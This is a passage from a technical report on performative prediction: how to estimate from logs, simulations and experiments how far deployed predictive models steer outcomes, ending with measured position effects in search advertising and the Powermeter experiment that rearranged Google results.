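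The method estimates the effect of showing one kind of content instead of another, as the algorithm produces it. If the algorithm's thrillers also tend to be shorter, the estimate includes the effect of their length. To calculate a steering gain, an analyst would still have to link the content shown to the forecasts behind it. The method also doesn't work when a system always shows the item with the highest score.

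A firm that controls the display can run an experiment to check whether such accidental variation is as good as random, but an outsider with only the logs cannot. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, estimates the effects of recommendations from idiosyncratic variation in them. As a check, it used a five-week experiment with eight arms of about a million users each. Each arm made one category of titles, such as films or unscripted programmes, more prominent at the expense of the rest.

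### A model more complex than the behaviour it predicts

Logs from a deterministic model can also identify M if the model's predictions have a shape that the direct effect of the features can't have. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give a quadratic example. The outcome is

y = αx + βŷ,

where α is the direct effect of the feature and β is the effect of the prediction. The deployed model predicts ŷ = γx² + ξx. The analyst knows that both effects are straight lines, but not their slopes, and looks for values α′ and β′ that fit the log. Matching the terms in x gives α′ + β′ξ = α + βξ, and matching the terms in x² gives β′γ = βγ. If γ is not zero, then β′ = β and α′ = α, so only the true values fit. If γ is zero, the second equation disappears and any pair satisfying the first will do, as on the platform.

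For instance, suppose the outcome is y = x + 0.5ŷ and the prediction is ŷ = x² + x. In the logged data, y = 1.5x + 0.5x². If the direct effect of x is assumed to be linear, the x² term must come from the prediction, and its coefficient gives β = 0.5. Subtracting 0.5ŷ from y leaves a direct effect of x.

Recovering the division depends on knowing the shape of the direct effect. If the direct effect were x + 0.2x², the logged data would follow y = 1.5x + 0.7x². An analyst who still assumed a linear direct effect would estimate β = 0.7 instead of 0.5, overstating the response to predictions by 40%. The fit would be perfect, so the analyst could not detect the mistake from the log.

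The general result requires the direct effect to belong to a known class of functions that is closed under addition, such as straight lines. The prediction must affect the outcome through a separate term with a constant slope, and the deployed model must not be a multiple of any function in the class. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call such a model "overparameterized", meaning that it is more complex than the direct effect, whatever its number of parameters. The result extends to curved responses when the direct effect and the response are both polynomials of some degree and the deployed model is a polynomial of a higher degree.

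The video platform can't use this method while its only feature is whether someone is a fan. Any function of a two-valued feature is a straight line, so no forecast can be more complex than the direct effect.

Retraining can also prevent this method from working. Suppose a team retrains with squared loss until its model is stable, and its model class includes the best possible predictor. The stable model f then equals the average outcome at each x, so f(x) = g(x) + αf(x), where g is the direct effect and α is now the strength of the response. Solving this gives f(x) = g(x)/(1 − α), a multiple of the direct effect. Apart from random training error, f then has no extra complexity that could separate its influence from the direct effect. Data from an accurate, well-maintained model is therefore poor evidence of that model's influence, at least with this method.

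Measuring the stable model more precisely doesn't solve that problem. On the platform, the stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.267, and even this exact value fits μ = 0.267 with no response, μ = 0.2 with ε = 0.25, or μ = 0.133 with ε = 0.5. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) constructs confidence regions for the performatively stable model and tests them on synthetic data, partly simulated education data and a system that routes requests among language models. Such a region could help a firm judge whether its baseline is close enough to stable to limit the learning gain.

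### Predictions that jump at a threshold

Many systems act on a category instead of a number, as when a bank approves or refuses an application or a hospital flags a patient. The prediction then jumps at some threshold in the features, while the features' direct effect on the outcome usually changes smoothly. Economists use such jumps in regression discontinuity designs, which compare people just above a threshold with people just below it.

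Suppose the platform predicts that anyone who watched at least 10 hours of a genre last month will watch a new video in it, and promotes the video only to those people. Without promotion, the chance of watching is 20% plus 3 points for each hour, and promotion adds 10 points (invented figures). The share of people who watch then jumps from 50% just below the threshold to 60% just above it. People with 9.9 and 10.1 hours are otherwise nearly identical, so the 10-point jump must come from promotion.

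Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that M can be identified from the log for everyone if the feature is continuous and the effects of feature and prediction are additive. Everyone in the promoted group has the same prediction, so any difference in viewing between people at 10 hours and people at 20 must come from the hours themselves. The analyst can estimate the direct effect of hours on each side of the threshold and use the jump at the threshold to join the two sides.

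If the effects don't add up, the jump measures promotion's effect only for people near the threshold. For example, promotion might add 10 points at 10 hours but nothing at 20, because heavy viewers would have found the video anyway. Without promotion, viewing would then rise from 50% at 10 hours to 90% at 20, instead of to 80%. The log would be the same in both cases, with viewing in the promoted group rising from 60% to 90%. The squared error of predicting with certainty that people will watch is the share who don't. Compared with promoting the video to nobody, the steering gain among promoted viewers is therefore 0.10 if the effects add up and 0.05 if the effect fades evenly to zero.

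The threshold must also determine what happens to people. Rounding the logged forecasts doesn't help if the display used the unrounded ones. The comparison also fails if people can move themselves across the threshold. For example, channels that pad their videos to reach a 40-minute threshold are not comparable to those that stay just below it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues exclude this by assuming that features don't respond to predictions.

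### A test on census records with simulated responses

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested predicting from predictions on census records of about 195,000 people in California, with income as the outcome. The features were real, but the researchers simulated how incomes responded to predictions, so they knew the true effect. In the main tests, the outcome was a linear function of the features, plus α times the prediction, plus random noise.

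The predictions in the training data came from a model fitted to the original incomes. Those in the test data came from a model fitted to randomly shuffled incomes, so they were very different. The experiment compared a meta-model that used the logged prediction as an input with an ordinary model that used only the features. A third model, trained directly on data from the new deployment, showed the best performance that could be expected.

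When the predictions in the training data came from a deterministic linear model, adding them as an input made extrapolation worse. The meta-model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction and forecast (1 + α) times its value. This fitted the training data well because the deployed model's predictions were almost identical to the direct effect of the features. Under a new model, the meta-model's systematic error is the difference between the direct effect and the new prediction, however weakly outcomes respond to predictions. The ordinary model attributed the whole outcome to the features, and its error is α times the same difference. At α = 0.5, the meta-model's error is therefore twice as large.

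On the platform, 70% of fans would watch under the flat forecast and the steering gain is 0.08, but an analyst could make the same two mistakes. Crediting everything to the forecast would give an ε of 0.75, only 50% of fans watching under the flat forecast, and a steering gain of 0.24. An analyst who credited everything to the features would expect 80% to watch and would find no steering gain.

The results changed when the training data met any of the three conditions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues added random noise to the deployed predictions, gave the deployed model squared terms and products of its features, or rounded its predictions. In each case the meta-model matched the one trained directly on the new deployment, while the ordinary model's error grew as the response got stronger.

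The experiments also varied how well the conditions held. With 200,000 records, a small amount of noise was enough. When both the direct effect and the meta-model were small neural networks with three hidden units, logging the prediction clearly helped once the deployed network had more than three hidden units. With 5,000 records, the error and its variance grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the old model's.

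In these tests, supervised learning can find a response that satisfies the assumptions. Because the researchers wrote the response themselves, the tests can't show how often the responses of real borrowers or viewers satisfy those assumptions.

### From a response function to the two gains

Once analysts have identified M, they can compute all four losses. For a yes-or-no outcome, M gives the probability p that someone with features x will say yes when model φ makes the prediction. If model θ forecasts q, that person's expected loss is p(1 − p) + (p − q)², as before, and averaging over everyone gives R(φ, θ). In the platform example, M(fan, 50%) = 0.7 gives the missing loss of 0.25, and therefore the steering gain of 0.08.

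For an outcome such as hours watched, squared error depends on the variance of hours as well as their average, so estimating the average is not enough. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that the analyst can estimate the expected loss under each prediction instead of the expected outcome. The conditions for identification are the same, provided that the loss is a continuous function of the features, outcome and prediction.

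The reliability of the answer depends on how far apart the two models are. Suppose the platform's log includes random forecasts for fans between 80% and 100%, and within this range viewing moves by a quarter of a point per point of forecast. For a baseline that forecasts 80%, the steering gain is 0.02, without any assumption about forecasts outside it. For the flat baseline, the log is consistent with a gain of 0.08, if the straight line continues down to 50%, or of only 0.02, if the display stops changing below 80% and lower forecasts have no further effect.

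Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend using such estimates for small updates that stay close to the logged model, and collecting new data after each update. This is sensible advice for a firm choosing its next release, but it is less useful for measuring how much a system has steered its users since it began, because that requires a comparison with a baseline far from the logged model.

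Interference between people is a more complicated problem. In the earlier example, 0.15 of the quarter-point response came from a viewer's own forecast and 0.10 from other people's. If those other people are the viewer's friends, and friends have similar features, a deterministic model gives them similar forecasts. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that in the extreme case, where each person's forecast equals the friends' average, a meta-model recovers the full 0.25, provided that one of the other conditions for identification holds. That figure is right for a change that affects everyone, whereas an experiment that changed one person's forecast at a time would find only 0.15. The meta-model no longer recovers the full response if identification comes from noise the platform adds independently for each viewer, because that noise changes the viewer's own forecast but hardly changes the friends'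 average.

### Following the same people over time

In a log that follows people for many weeks, variation also comes from unexpected events in their lives, which change what they watch and, in turn, what the platform recommends. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, show how to use this variation to estimate the effect of the platform's actions, even if the platform never randomises and its rule is deterministic.

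In their model, x(t) is what a person consumes in week t, such as hours of a genre, and u(t) is the platform's action, such as the number of videos it recommends:

- x(t) = f(x(t − 1)) + g(u(t − 1)) + ξ(t)
- u(t) = h(x(t)) + r(u(t − 1))

The function f describes how much interest carries over from one week to the next, and g describes the effect of the recommendations. The term ξ(t) is an outside shock, such as a news event. The functions h and r describe how the platform's action depends on recent viewing and on its previous action. The target is the difference in average consumption between two actions.

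For example, suppose the platform recommends one video for every hour watched that week, plus half as many as it recommended the week before (invented figures). Two viewers both watched 4 hours last week. Two weeks ago, a news event led the first viewer to watch more, so the platform sent that viewer 10 recommendations and the second viewer 4. Last week the first viewer got 4 + 5 = 9 recommendations and the second got 4 + 2 = 6. If many pairs like this differ by 0.6 hours this week, each of the 3 extra recommendations adds 0.2 hours.

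The comparison is fair only if what happened two weeks ago affects this week's viewing solely through last week's hours and recommendations, which is called the Markov assumption. If the news event left the first viewer with a lasting interest that last week's 4 hours don't reflect, the estimated effect of the recommendations will include the effect of that interest.

The platform's rule also matters. If it looked only at last week's viewing, both viewers would have received the same number of recommendations. Cheng and colleagues require a "responsive" platform, meaning that its earlier actions pass the shock on to later ones strongly enough to produce any possible action. They show that a recommender that updates its parameters slightly each week generally meets this requirement.

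The paper's main theorem shows that shocks in two consecutive weeks are enough to identify the effect, but that a shock in one week is not enough in general. The earlier shock changes the recommendations, and the later one separately changes last week's viewing, so the two don't always change together. The shocks must be independent from week to week and able to push viewing to any level. A popular series that keeps people watching for two months would violate independence.

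One shock can be enough if all four functions are linear and the analyst observes at least two earlier weeks. Longer records make the conditions on the platform's rule easier to satisfy. Linearity is a strong assumption for viewing habits, and Cheng and colleagues defend it mainly by pointing to its success in control theory.

One test of the approach used a simulated recommender with 2,000 users and 1,000 items in four topics. A user's rating rose by one point if any of the last three recommendations had been on the same topic. The aim was to estimate the average rating one user would give if the system recommended a particular topic. For a widely used type of recommender that kept retraining, the estimate was 4.74 and the true value about 4.76. For a recommender that chose at random, the figures were 4.61 and 4.65. When the first recommender's parameters were frozen, the estimate was further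 from the true value.

In the simulation, adjusting for only the most recent rating gave the best estimates, although users remembered three recommendations. When the analysis used three past ratings to match the users' memory, 4 or 5 of about 27 combinations of history and topic never occurred in 751 rounds, so the estimate was undefined unless the researchers filled the gaps with a guess. Using a shorter history leaves some confounding unadjusted but makes it more likely that the log contains every comparison the method needs. These results are for one user and one topic in a simple simulated world, and for the other three topics there were often too few data even with two past ratings.

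Cheng and colleagues found a similar trade-off in real avocado sales data, with price as the action and purchases as the response. They combined records from two American regions between 2015 and 2018 and varied the length of history they adjusted for. The length strongly affected how much the estimates varied when they resampled the data, and they concluded that the benefit of a short history outweighed the error it might introduce. The true response of buyers to price is unknown, so this test can show how stable the estimates are but not whether they are correct.

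Such an estimate could give an outside investigator a lower bound on a platform's performative power, as Cheng and colleagues point out. Calculating the steering gain from it takes another step, because the effect after one week can differ from the lasting effect. Suppose viewers watch 5 hours a week, a new model predicts 6, and its deployment adds 5 recommendations a week, each of which adds 0.2 hours of viewing. Viewing rises to 6 hours in the first week, which removes the model's bias and lowers its squared error by 1. If half of any extra viewing carries over to the following week, viewing eventually rises to 7 hours. The model's prediction is then an hour too low instead of an hour too high, so the steering gain is zero.

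## Can a model of people's responses stand in for an experiment?

The platform's year of logs under θ = 0.4 gave one equation, μ + 0.4ε = 0.3, for two unknowns. If the platform also deploys θ = 0.2, 75% of fans watch, which gives a second equation, μ + 0.2ε = 0.25. Subtracting the two gives ε = 0.25, and then μ = 0.2.

With these two numbers, an analyst can compute R(φ, θ) for any pair of models, including ones that nobody has deployed. For example, the platform has no records from either the flat forecast or the model θ = 0.3, which forecasts 80% for fans. The flat forecast would have a live loss of 0.25. The model θ = 0.3 would have a loss of 0.22 on the flat forecast's viewers and a live loss of 0.175. The learning gain is therefore 0.03 and the steering gain is 0.045.

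Estimating ε from two deployments works only if people's response is linear and nothing else changed between them. Suppose the popular series from the earlier example starts and raises μ by 0.04 just before the platform switches to θ = 0.2. Then 79% of fans watch under θ = 0.2, and the same algebra gives ε = 0.05, which lowers the estimated steering gain of the optimal model from 0.08 to 0.016. The platform can avoid this error by running both models at once on randomly chosen groups, but that is an experiment, and the fitted line then only saves the platform from testing every other model too.

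Extrapolation also magnifies sampling error. The two-arm test estimated the steering gain to within about 0.056 with 290 people per arm. Deploying at 0.2 and 0.4 and extending the line down to the flat forecast takes about 1,100 people per deployment to get the same margin.

### Fitting the map from many random deployments

A model with many parameters needs more than two deployments. Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method for location families, in which each observation equals a baseline value plus a shift proportional to the model's parameters.

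In the first stage, the firm deploys randomly drawn models, records one observation under each, and estimates the shift by ordinary least squares. It then deploys the model with all parameters set to zero, which causes no shift, and collects the same number of baseline observations. In the second stage, the firm works offline, adding each candidate model's estimated shift to every baseline observation and calculating the average loss. It chooses the candidate with the lowest average loss. An analyst needs the same baseline observations to calculate the learning gain relative to the zero model.

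The alternative is to treat the performative risk as a black box, making small changes to the live model and measuring how the loss changes. For a model with d parameters, getting within Δ of the lowest possible risk takes on the order of d²/Δ² observations this way and d/Δ with the two-stage method. With 10 parameters and Δ = 0.01, that is a million observations versus a thousand, ignoring constants.

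Miller and colleagues found a similar difference in a simulation of loan applicants who change their features. When the applicants responded weakly, a few thousand observations were enough for the two-stage method, while the black-box method had not fully converged after a million. However, the simulated applicants changed their features in exactly the way the two-stage method assumes.

### When the assumed response has the wrong shape

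*Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) studies what happens when people don't respond in the assumed way. It covers any method that deploys a range of models, fits a distribution map from a chosen family, and then picks the model that would be best if that map were correct.

In one example, a coin's bias depends on the forecast through a linear and a quadratic term, but the analyst fits only a straight line. If the deployed forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fitted slope converges to the linear coefficient plus three quarters of the quadratic one. More data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

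Their main result is that the chosen model's true performative risk is at most 2e above the best model's, where e is the largest gap, over all available models, between true performative risk and the risk computed from the fitted map. The chosen model's true risk is at most e above its computed risk. Its computed risk is no higher than the best model's computed risk, which is at most e above the best model's true risk.

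Part of e is statistical error, which for a broad class of problems shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The rest comes from the model having the wrong shape, and more data doesn't reduce it. Lin and Zrnic argue that a wrong model can still be the better choice, because methods that don't use a model learn slowly. They cite an algorithm whose error shrinks as n to the power −1/(d + 1). With 10 parameters (d = 10), halving that error takes about 2,000 times as much data, compared with four times as much for the 1/√n term.

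This result concerns the choice of a model, and a map can be good enough for that choice but still divide the gain wrongly between accuracy and steering. Suppose the share of fans on the platform who watch follows the curve 0.5 + 0.233 + 0.417θ². The share is 75% at θ = 0.2 and 80% at θ = 0.4, so the straight line fits both deployments perfectly. Among models from θ = 0 to θ = 0.4, the line and the curve both give θ = 0.4 the lowest performative risk, 0.17, so an analyst who uses the line picks the right model and predicts its loss correctly.

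| | Fans who would watch under the flat forecast | Learning gain at θ = 0.4 | Steering gain at θ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted straight line | 70% | 0 | 0.08 |
| True curve | 73.3% | 0.027 | 0.053 |

A third deployment could reveal the curve, depending on which θ the platform chooses. At θ = 0.3, the line predicts that 77.5% of fans will watch and the curve predicts 77.1%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 120,000 viewers in each deployment. At θ = 0, the predictions differ by 3.3 points, and about 7,800 viewers in each are enough. But θ = 0 is the baseline, and with records from the baseline, the platform can measure the steering gain without the line.

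Lin and Zrnic also consider a population in which most people behave as the model assumes and a share p behaves arbitrarily. The fitted map then differs from the true one by at most p in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The optimal model's loss on any viewer is either 0.01 or 0.81, so if 5% of the platform's viewers behaved arbitrarily, its estimated loss could be wrong by up to 0.04 on each of the two populations. The estimated steering gain could then be wrong by 0.08, which is the size of the gain.

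*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) restates Lin and Zrnic's bound and concludes that the plug-in method finds the optimum accurately if the misspecification is small enough. The platform can't tell from its two deployments whether the misspecification is that small, because the straight line fits both exactly.

### Inferring what it costs people to change

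Economists often derive people's responses from an account of what people want, called a microfoundation. *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a person with features z moves to the features z′ that maximise the benefit under the deployed model minus the cost of changing. It also assumes that the firm knows the benefit, for instance because the benefit is the model's own score, but has to estimate the cost.

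Guessing how costly it is for people to change a feature can lead to worse predictions than predicting zero for everyone. In one of the paper's examples, people raise a feature to get a higher prediction while the outcome stays the same. Suppose there is a single feature with a true slope of 1, and the firm thinks changing it is ten times as costly as it really is. The firm chooses a slope of about 0.59 and expects a squared error of 0.29 above the noise. The actual error above the noise is 12.3, compared with 1 for predicting zero for everyone. These numbers are illustrative and computed from the paper's formulas.

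A handful of deployments can't reveal an arbitrary cost function, because we observe only one move per model from each type of person. Bracale and colleagues therefore restrict the cost to a Bregman divergence, which is defined by a bowl-shaped function g. The cost of moving from z to z′ is how far g(z′) lies above the tangent line to g at z. If g is ½Mz², this gives the familiar quadratic cost, ½M(z′ − z)².

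When a person makes the best move from old features z to new features z′, the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost, so g′(z′) − B′(z′) = g′(z), where g′ and B′ are the slopes of g and the benefit. The left side depends only on the new features and the right side only on the old ones. So if the analyst has the correct g, applying g′ − B′ to everyone's new features must produce the same distribution as applying g′ to everyone's old features.

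The algorithm searches for a g that makes this happen. It starts with a guess, transforms the data from before and after deployment, and finds the distribution closest to all the transformed sets, using a version of the Wasserstein distance based on squared distances. It then adjusts g to bring each set closer to that distribution, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The analyst doesn't need to match each person's records from before and after deployment. One anonymous sample from each period determines the cost if the benefit is strictly concave (each further change adds less) and peaks at some finite point.

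Suppose a video platform's ranking rewards creators with 2 points per extra minute, and average video length rises from 30 to 35 minutes (these figures are again invented). With a quadratic cost, M is 2/5 = 0.4, and the fitted model predicts that a reward of 3 points per minute would add 7.5 minutes to the original 30. If the cost really grew with the fourth power of the change, which is not a Bregman divergence, creators would add only about 5.7 minutes. Both costs fit the first deployment equally well.

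Bracale and colleagues tested the method on a public credit-scoring dataset, using borrowers' real features but simulating their responses. In the first test, borrowers changed how much of their credit limit they used, and the method had 200 records from before deployment and 200 from after.

The estimated cost was close to the truth only when the benefit function was right. Using a logarithm in place of a square root, for example, badly biased the cost estimate. The predicted moves stayed accurate even then, because the error in the cost offset the error in the benefit, though they got worse for models that pushed people further than the one in the data. A wrong benefit function is therefore less of a problem for an analyst who wants the two gains, which depend only on where people move, than for one who wants to know how much the moves cost borrowers.

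The second test used three features: credit use, the ratio of debt to income, and monthly income. The researchers published a series of random classifiers, collected 250 records under each, estimated a quadratic cost from the records, and optimised a classifier against that estimate. They compared the result with repeated retraining, a gradient method that assumes normally distributed data, the least-squares method from Miller and colleagues, and an oracle that knew the true response. They report that their method approached the oracle as the number of classifiers grew and converged much faster than the baselines. Retraining is meant to find the stable model, so there was no reason to expect it to match the oracle. The simulated borrowers also had a quadratic cost, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when borrowers behave differently.

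The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows. It bounds the squared error of the estimated cost parameters by a constant times n to the power −2/d, where n is the number of records and d is the number of features. Halving that bound takes 4 times as many records with 4 features, and 32 times as many with 10.

### A field test in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran a test on people who could really respond. Some lenders in Kenya score applicants by how they use their phones, which gives applicants a reason to change that use. The researchers built a smartphone app that recorded similar behaviour and paid participants to change particular habits. From the responses they estimated how costly each habit was to manipulate, then built decision rules that anticipated the manipulation. These rules outperformed those from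 standard supervised learning.

This is better evidence than a simulation, because participants were free to depart from the assumed cost function. But the costs came from randomised payments, so the model of behaviour extended an experiment rather than replacing one. The test also concerned manipulated features, so it doesn't show that a similar model could predict how forecasts change outcomes, as when a display persuades fans to watch.

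### Knowing the response in advance

An analyst who already knows how people will respond doesn't need to deploy the model. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, consider yes-or-no predictions that don't change people's features but shift their outcomes linearly. If a person's outcome would have been "yes" with probability p, that probability becomes a₁p + a₂ after a "yes" prediction and a₃p + a₄ after a "no" prediction.

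A "yes" prediction is then wrong with probability 1 − a₁p − a₂, and a "no" prediction with probability a₃p + a₄. Both are linear in p, so the analyst can replace p with each person's outcome from before deployment and average the results. This gives an unbiased estimate of the performative risk, one that is right on average over repeated samples. With enough data, minimising this estimate finds a nearly optimal classifier whenever ordinary learning would succeed with the same class of classifiers.

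Suppose the platform predicts that all fans will watch and nobody else will. On the original viewers, 70% of fans and 30% of the others watch, so the error rate is 30%. Suppose also, using invented values, that a₁ = a₃ = 0.9, a₂ = 0.1 and a₄ = 0. After deployment, 73% of fans and 27% of the others watch, so the error rate is 27%. The steering gain of 3 percentage points comes entirely from the four constants.

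With only partial knowledge of how people respond, even the sign of the steering gain can be uncertain. If a₂ could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.1 and a₄ anywhere from 0 to 0.05, the steering gain lies between −2 and +3 points. For choosing a classifier, Kirev and colleagues add up the widths of the intervals, here 0.1 in total. Using the midpoints adds at most that total to the bound on error relative to the best classifier, however large the sample. They also prove that for any learning algorithm, there is a case in which, with probability at least one half, its error exceeds the best classifier's by at least a quarter of the total width.

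The method also works when features shift, if the analyst knows how much more or less common each kind of record will become and deployment creates no new kinds of record.

The experiments used synthetic, credit and income data with simulated shifts. On the synthetic data, patients given a bad prognosis became more likely to get worse. When this effect was strongest, every bad prognosis came true, so a model could reach 100% accuracy by giving everyone a bad prognosis. The method minimises performative risk, so it correctly found such models. Their 100% accuracy is evidence of steering, and the models learned nothing about the patients.

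### Confidence regions under retraining

All of these estimates need error bars, and feedback makes ordinary ones too narrow. Each retraining uses data that the previous model helped create, so that model's sampling error carries over. On the platform, retraining turns a model θ into μ + εθ, so with ε = 0.25, an error of one point in this round's forecast adds a quarter of a point to the next. If every round adds the same amount of fresh sampling error, the variance settles at 1/(1 − ε²) times that of one round, which is 1.07 times for ε = 0.25 and 2.29 times for ε = 0.75.

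*Statistical Inference under Performativity* derives the general version of this calculation. When the response is unknown, the method estimates how strongly errors carry over by also deploying slightly altered models, one for each parameter in each round. The paper's 2025 version suggests doing this by, for example, setting slightly different prices in different local markets. The method then fits a model of how the data change with the parameters, and the guarantee requires that model to include the true response.

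One simulation had a lender whose rates drive away low-risk borrowers. The researchers made the feedback strong and ran the simulation 10,000 times, with 10,000 new records per round of training. A 95% interval should contain the stable model in about 95% of runs. After one round, the trained model was still far from the stable model, and an ordinary interval contained the stable model in 4.43% of runs. After 20 rounds, an interval that ignored inherited error contained it in 92.11% of runs, and the full method's interval contained it in 96.60%. With milder feedback, accounting for inherited error made almost no difference (95.23% against 95.24%).

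The full method exceeds 95% coverage because it widens the interval by an upper limit on a bias it cannot remove. This bias is the gap that remains between the retrained model and the stable model after any finite number of rounds, even with unlimited data. On the platform, starting from the flat forecast, the gap is 0.267 at first and about 0.001 after four rounds. The upper limit depends on how strongly people respond across all models, but the altered deployments measure the response only near the models in use, so the team has to justify the limit separately. Both versions leave a direct method for the stable model to future work.

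These regions cover only the model's parameters, not its performative risk, the performatively optimal model or either gain. But if the platform knew that its current θ was within 0.01 of the stable model, and that ε was 0.25, no replacement could have a learning gain above (0.75 × 0.01)², or about 0.00006. An interval for the steering gain would also have to reflect uncertainty about how the other model's viewers behave, which a region around the stable model does not measure.

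## How far do search engines and recommender systems move what people choose?

In the video platform example, the rate at which viewers follow forecasts was invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Researchers have measured how far real people follow search engines and recommenders, usually by changing where an item appears, or whether it appears at all, and counting the resulting clicks or plays. These counts show how many choices moved, which bears directly on performative power. They don't measure how much a prediction loss fell, so working out a steering gain from them takes further assumptions.

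### Swapping the first two items

Hardt and colleagues proposed a method, discrete display design, for turning existing studies of position into lower bounds on performative power. Suppose a platform has two display slots, and the first is more likely to catch a viewer's eye. The platform scores every item for every viewer and shows each viewer the two highest-scoring items in order. It can make small changes to the scores, each of up to δ, the largest current gap between any viewer's top two scores.

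Suppose, using invented figures, that one viewer's top two scores are 0.80 and 0.75, another's are 0.90 and 0.60, and no viewer has a wider gap. Then δ is 0.30. The platform can reverse the order for the second viewer by lowering the top score by 0.2 and raising the other by 0.2. It can do the same for everyone else with smaller changes, so a single action can swap the top two items for all viewers.

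The lower bound follows in three steps. First, power is the largest average change over all available actions, so it is at least the average change from the swap. Second, Hardt and colleagues measure each viewer's change by adding up the changes in the probability of consuming each item, and this sum is at least the change for the item that started on top. Third, the average size of the top item's changes across viewers is at least the size of their average, because opposite changes partly cancel in an average. The size of that average is the causal effect of position, which is how much less often people consume the top item when it trades places with the second.

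The argument assumes that the order one viewer sees doesn't affect what other viewers choose. A typical position study reverses the order for some people, but the action in the proof reverses it for everyone. If viewers talk to each other about what they watched, the effect of reversing it for everyone could be larger or smaller than the study's estimate.

### Advertisements that nearly tied

Hardt and colleagues applied this bound to search advertising, using estimates from Narayanan and Kalyanam's *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators* (2015). Search engines auction positions on the page, so the ads at the top differ from those below in many ways besides position. An advertiser can't remove these differences by randomising its own bids, because its position also depends on its competitors' bids.

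Narayanan and Kalyanam used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a threshold. According to the course notes *Advertising Response Measurement*, the search engine ranks ads by a score that combines the bid with a measure of the ad's quality. When two ads have almost the same score, a tiny difference decides which one ranks higher, so the two are otherwise comparable.

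This requires the competitors' scores, which an advertiser normally does not see. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, a national chain had bought three of its competitors, and for a time all four firms kept running separate advertising strategies. The researchers could therefore analyse the bids, positions, clicks, sales and quality scores of all four.

Comparing average clicks across ad positions suggested very large position effects, but the regression discontinuity estimates were much smaller, and only some positions had an effect. Position mattered more for smaller advertisers and for consumers who had little experience with the keyword for that advertiser. It mattered less at weekends and when the search phrase named a specific brand or product.

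Moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per impression, a 21% increase over the second slot's average click rate of 0.0233. Hardt and colleagues treat each search as a separate viewer and conclude that the search engine's performative power is at least 0.0048.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A regression discontinuity measures the effect for ads that nearly tied, but the bound depends on the average over all searches, including those where one ad was far stronger. A strong brand might keep most of its clicks in either slot, which would make the average effect smaller. The estimate also comes from four firms selling in one category.

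A change in clicks may not bring an equal change in purchases. For *Location, Location, Location*, Agarwal, Hosanagar and Smith (2011) ran a field experiment with an online retailer's search ads. Ads further down the page got fewer clicks, but a larger share of those clicks led to a purchase, so the top position was not necessarily the most profitable. Measuring a search engine's power over choices by purchases could therefore give a quite different figure from measuring it by clicks.

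### The Powermeter experiment

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues designed their search experiment to measure performative power. They couldn't change Google's or Bing's ranking, so they built a Chrome extension, Powermeter, that rearranges the results on the user's screen.

When a participant enters a search, the extension hides the page, assigns the search to a group at random, rearranges the page accordingly and then reveals it. This takes about 40 milliseconds, too short to notice. The extension stores the assignment, so reloading the page or repeating the search shows the same arrangement. It records which element the participant clicked and what was on the page, but not the search itself or the websites visited.

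There was a control group and six alternative arrangements:

| Group | Change to the page |
|---|---|
| Control | None |
| Swap 1–2 | First and second results trade places |
| Swap 1–3 | First and third results trade places |
| Swap 2–3 | Second and third results trade places |
| Hide ads and boxes | Top ads and shopping boxes disappear |
| Hide ads and boxes, swap 1–2 | Both changes at once |
| Hide boxes | Only shopping boxes disappear |

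The first three swaps involve ordinary, unpaid results. A shopping box is a panel of products with pictures that Google places above or beside those results. The researchers chose these arrangements as mild versions of the conduct at issue in the European Commission's Google Shopping case.

They also kept the changes mild because the experiment assumes that a rearranged page doesn't affect how someone behaves in later searches. If the results became noticeably worse, participants might stop trusting the top of the page. An experiment on Bing in the Commission's investigation ended after a week because of this problem. In a trial round of Powermeter, users' feedback gave no sign that they had noticed the changes.

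The experiment ran from September 2023 to January 2024, and the 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. The researchers excluded clicks from each participant's first four days, in case being aware of the study changed how people behaved, and clicks where the extension couldn't reliably identify the elements on the page. That left 45,625 clicks. Google accounted for 98.9% of the clicks. Bing had only about 600 searches, so the researchers tested only the swap of the first two results there.

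On Google, the first result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it was second, a fall of 19 percentage points, or 44% of its clicks. The paper's introduction gives 42% for the same change, but the rounded rates fit the 44% in its results section. When the first result moved down two places, its share fell by 27 points, to about 16%. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when it moved down one place. The effect appeared larger on Bing, but the estimate is imprecise.

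Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call the change in an item's click rate the performativity gap. The largest gap for the first result, 27 points, is a lower bound on Google's performative power over clicks on that result. The bound depends on which outcomes the analyst counts. The extension sent a record each time someone clicked, so these rates appear to be shares of clicks, which means that every click the first result lost went to something else on the page. Hardt and colleagues use a distance that adds up the changes for all items, and by that measure the same swap gives at least 54 points.

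The bound also depends on which actions are considered. If Google could remove the first result, that result would lose all 43 points because nobody could click on it. That loss would reflect only Google's control of the page, whereas the swaps keep every result available and measure how far people follow the order.

### Ads, boxes and order together

The extension could only hide or reorder elements, so the researchers measured the effect of ads and shopping boxes by hiding them. To isolate the effect of the box, they compared the normal page with one where only the box was hidden. To find the combined effect of ads and boxes, they compared the normal page with one where both were hidden. They then repeated both comparisons, replacing the normal page with one where the first two results were swapped. They used only the searches for which Google would normally show a shopping box, which were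 3.2% of the total.

| Change to the page | Share of its clicks that the first result lost |
|---|---|
| Add the shopping box | 23% |
| Add the box and ads | 44% |
| Add the box and move the result down one place | 53% |
| Add the box and ads and move the result down one place | 66% |

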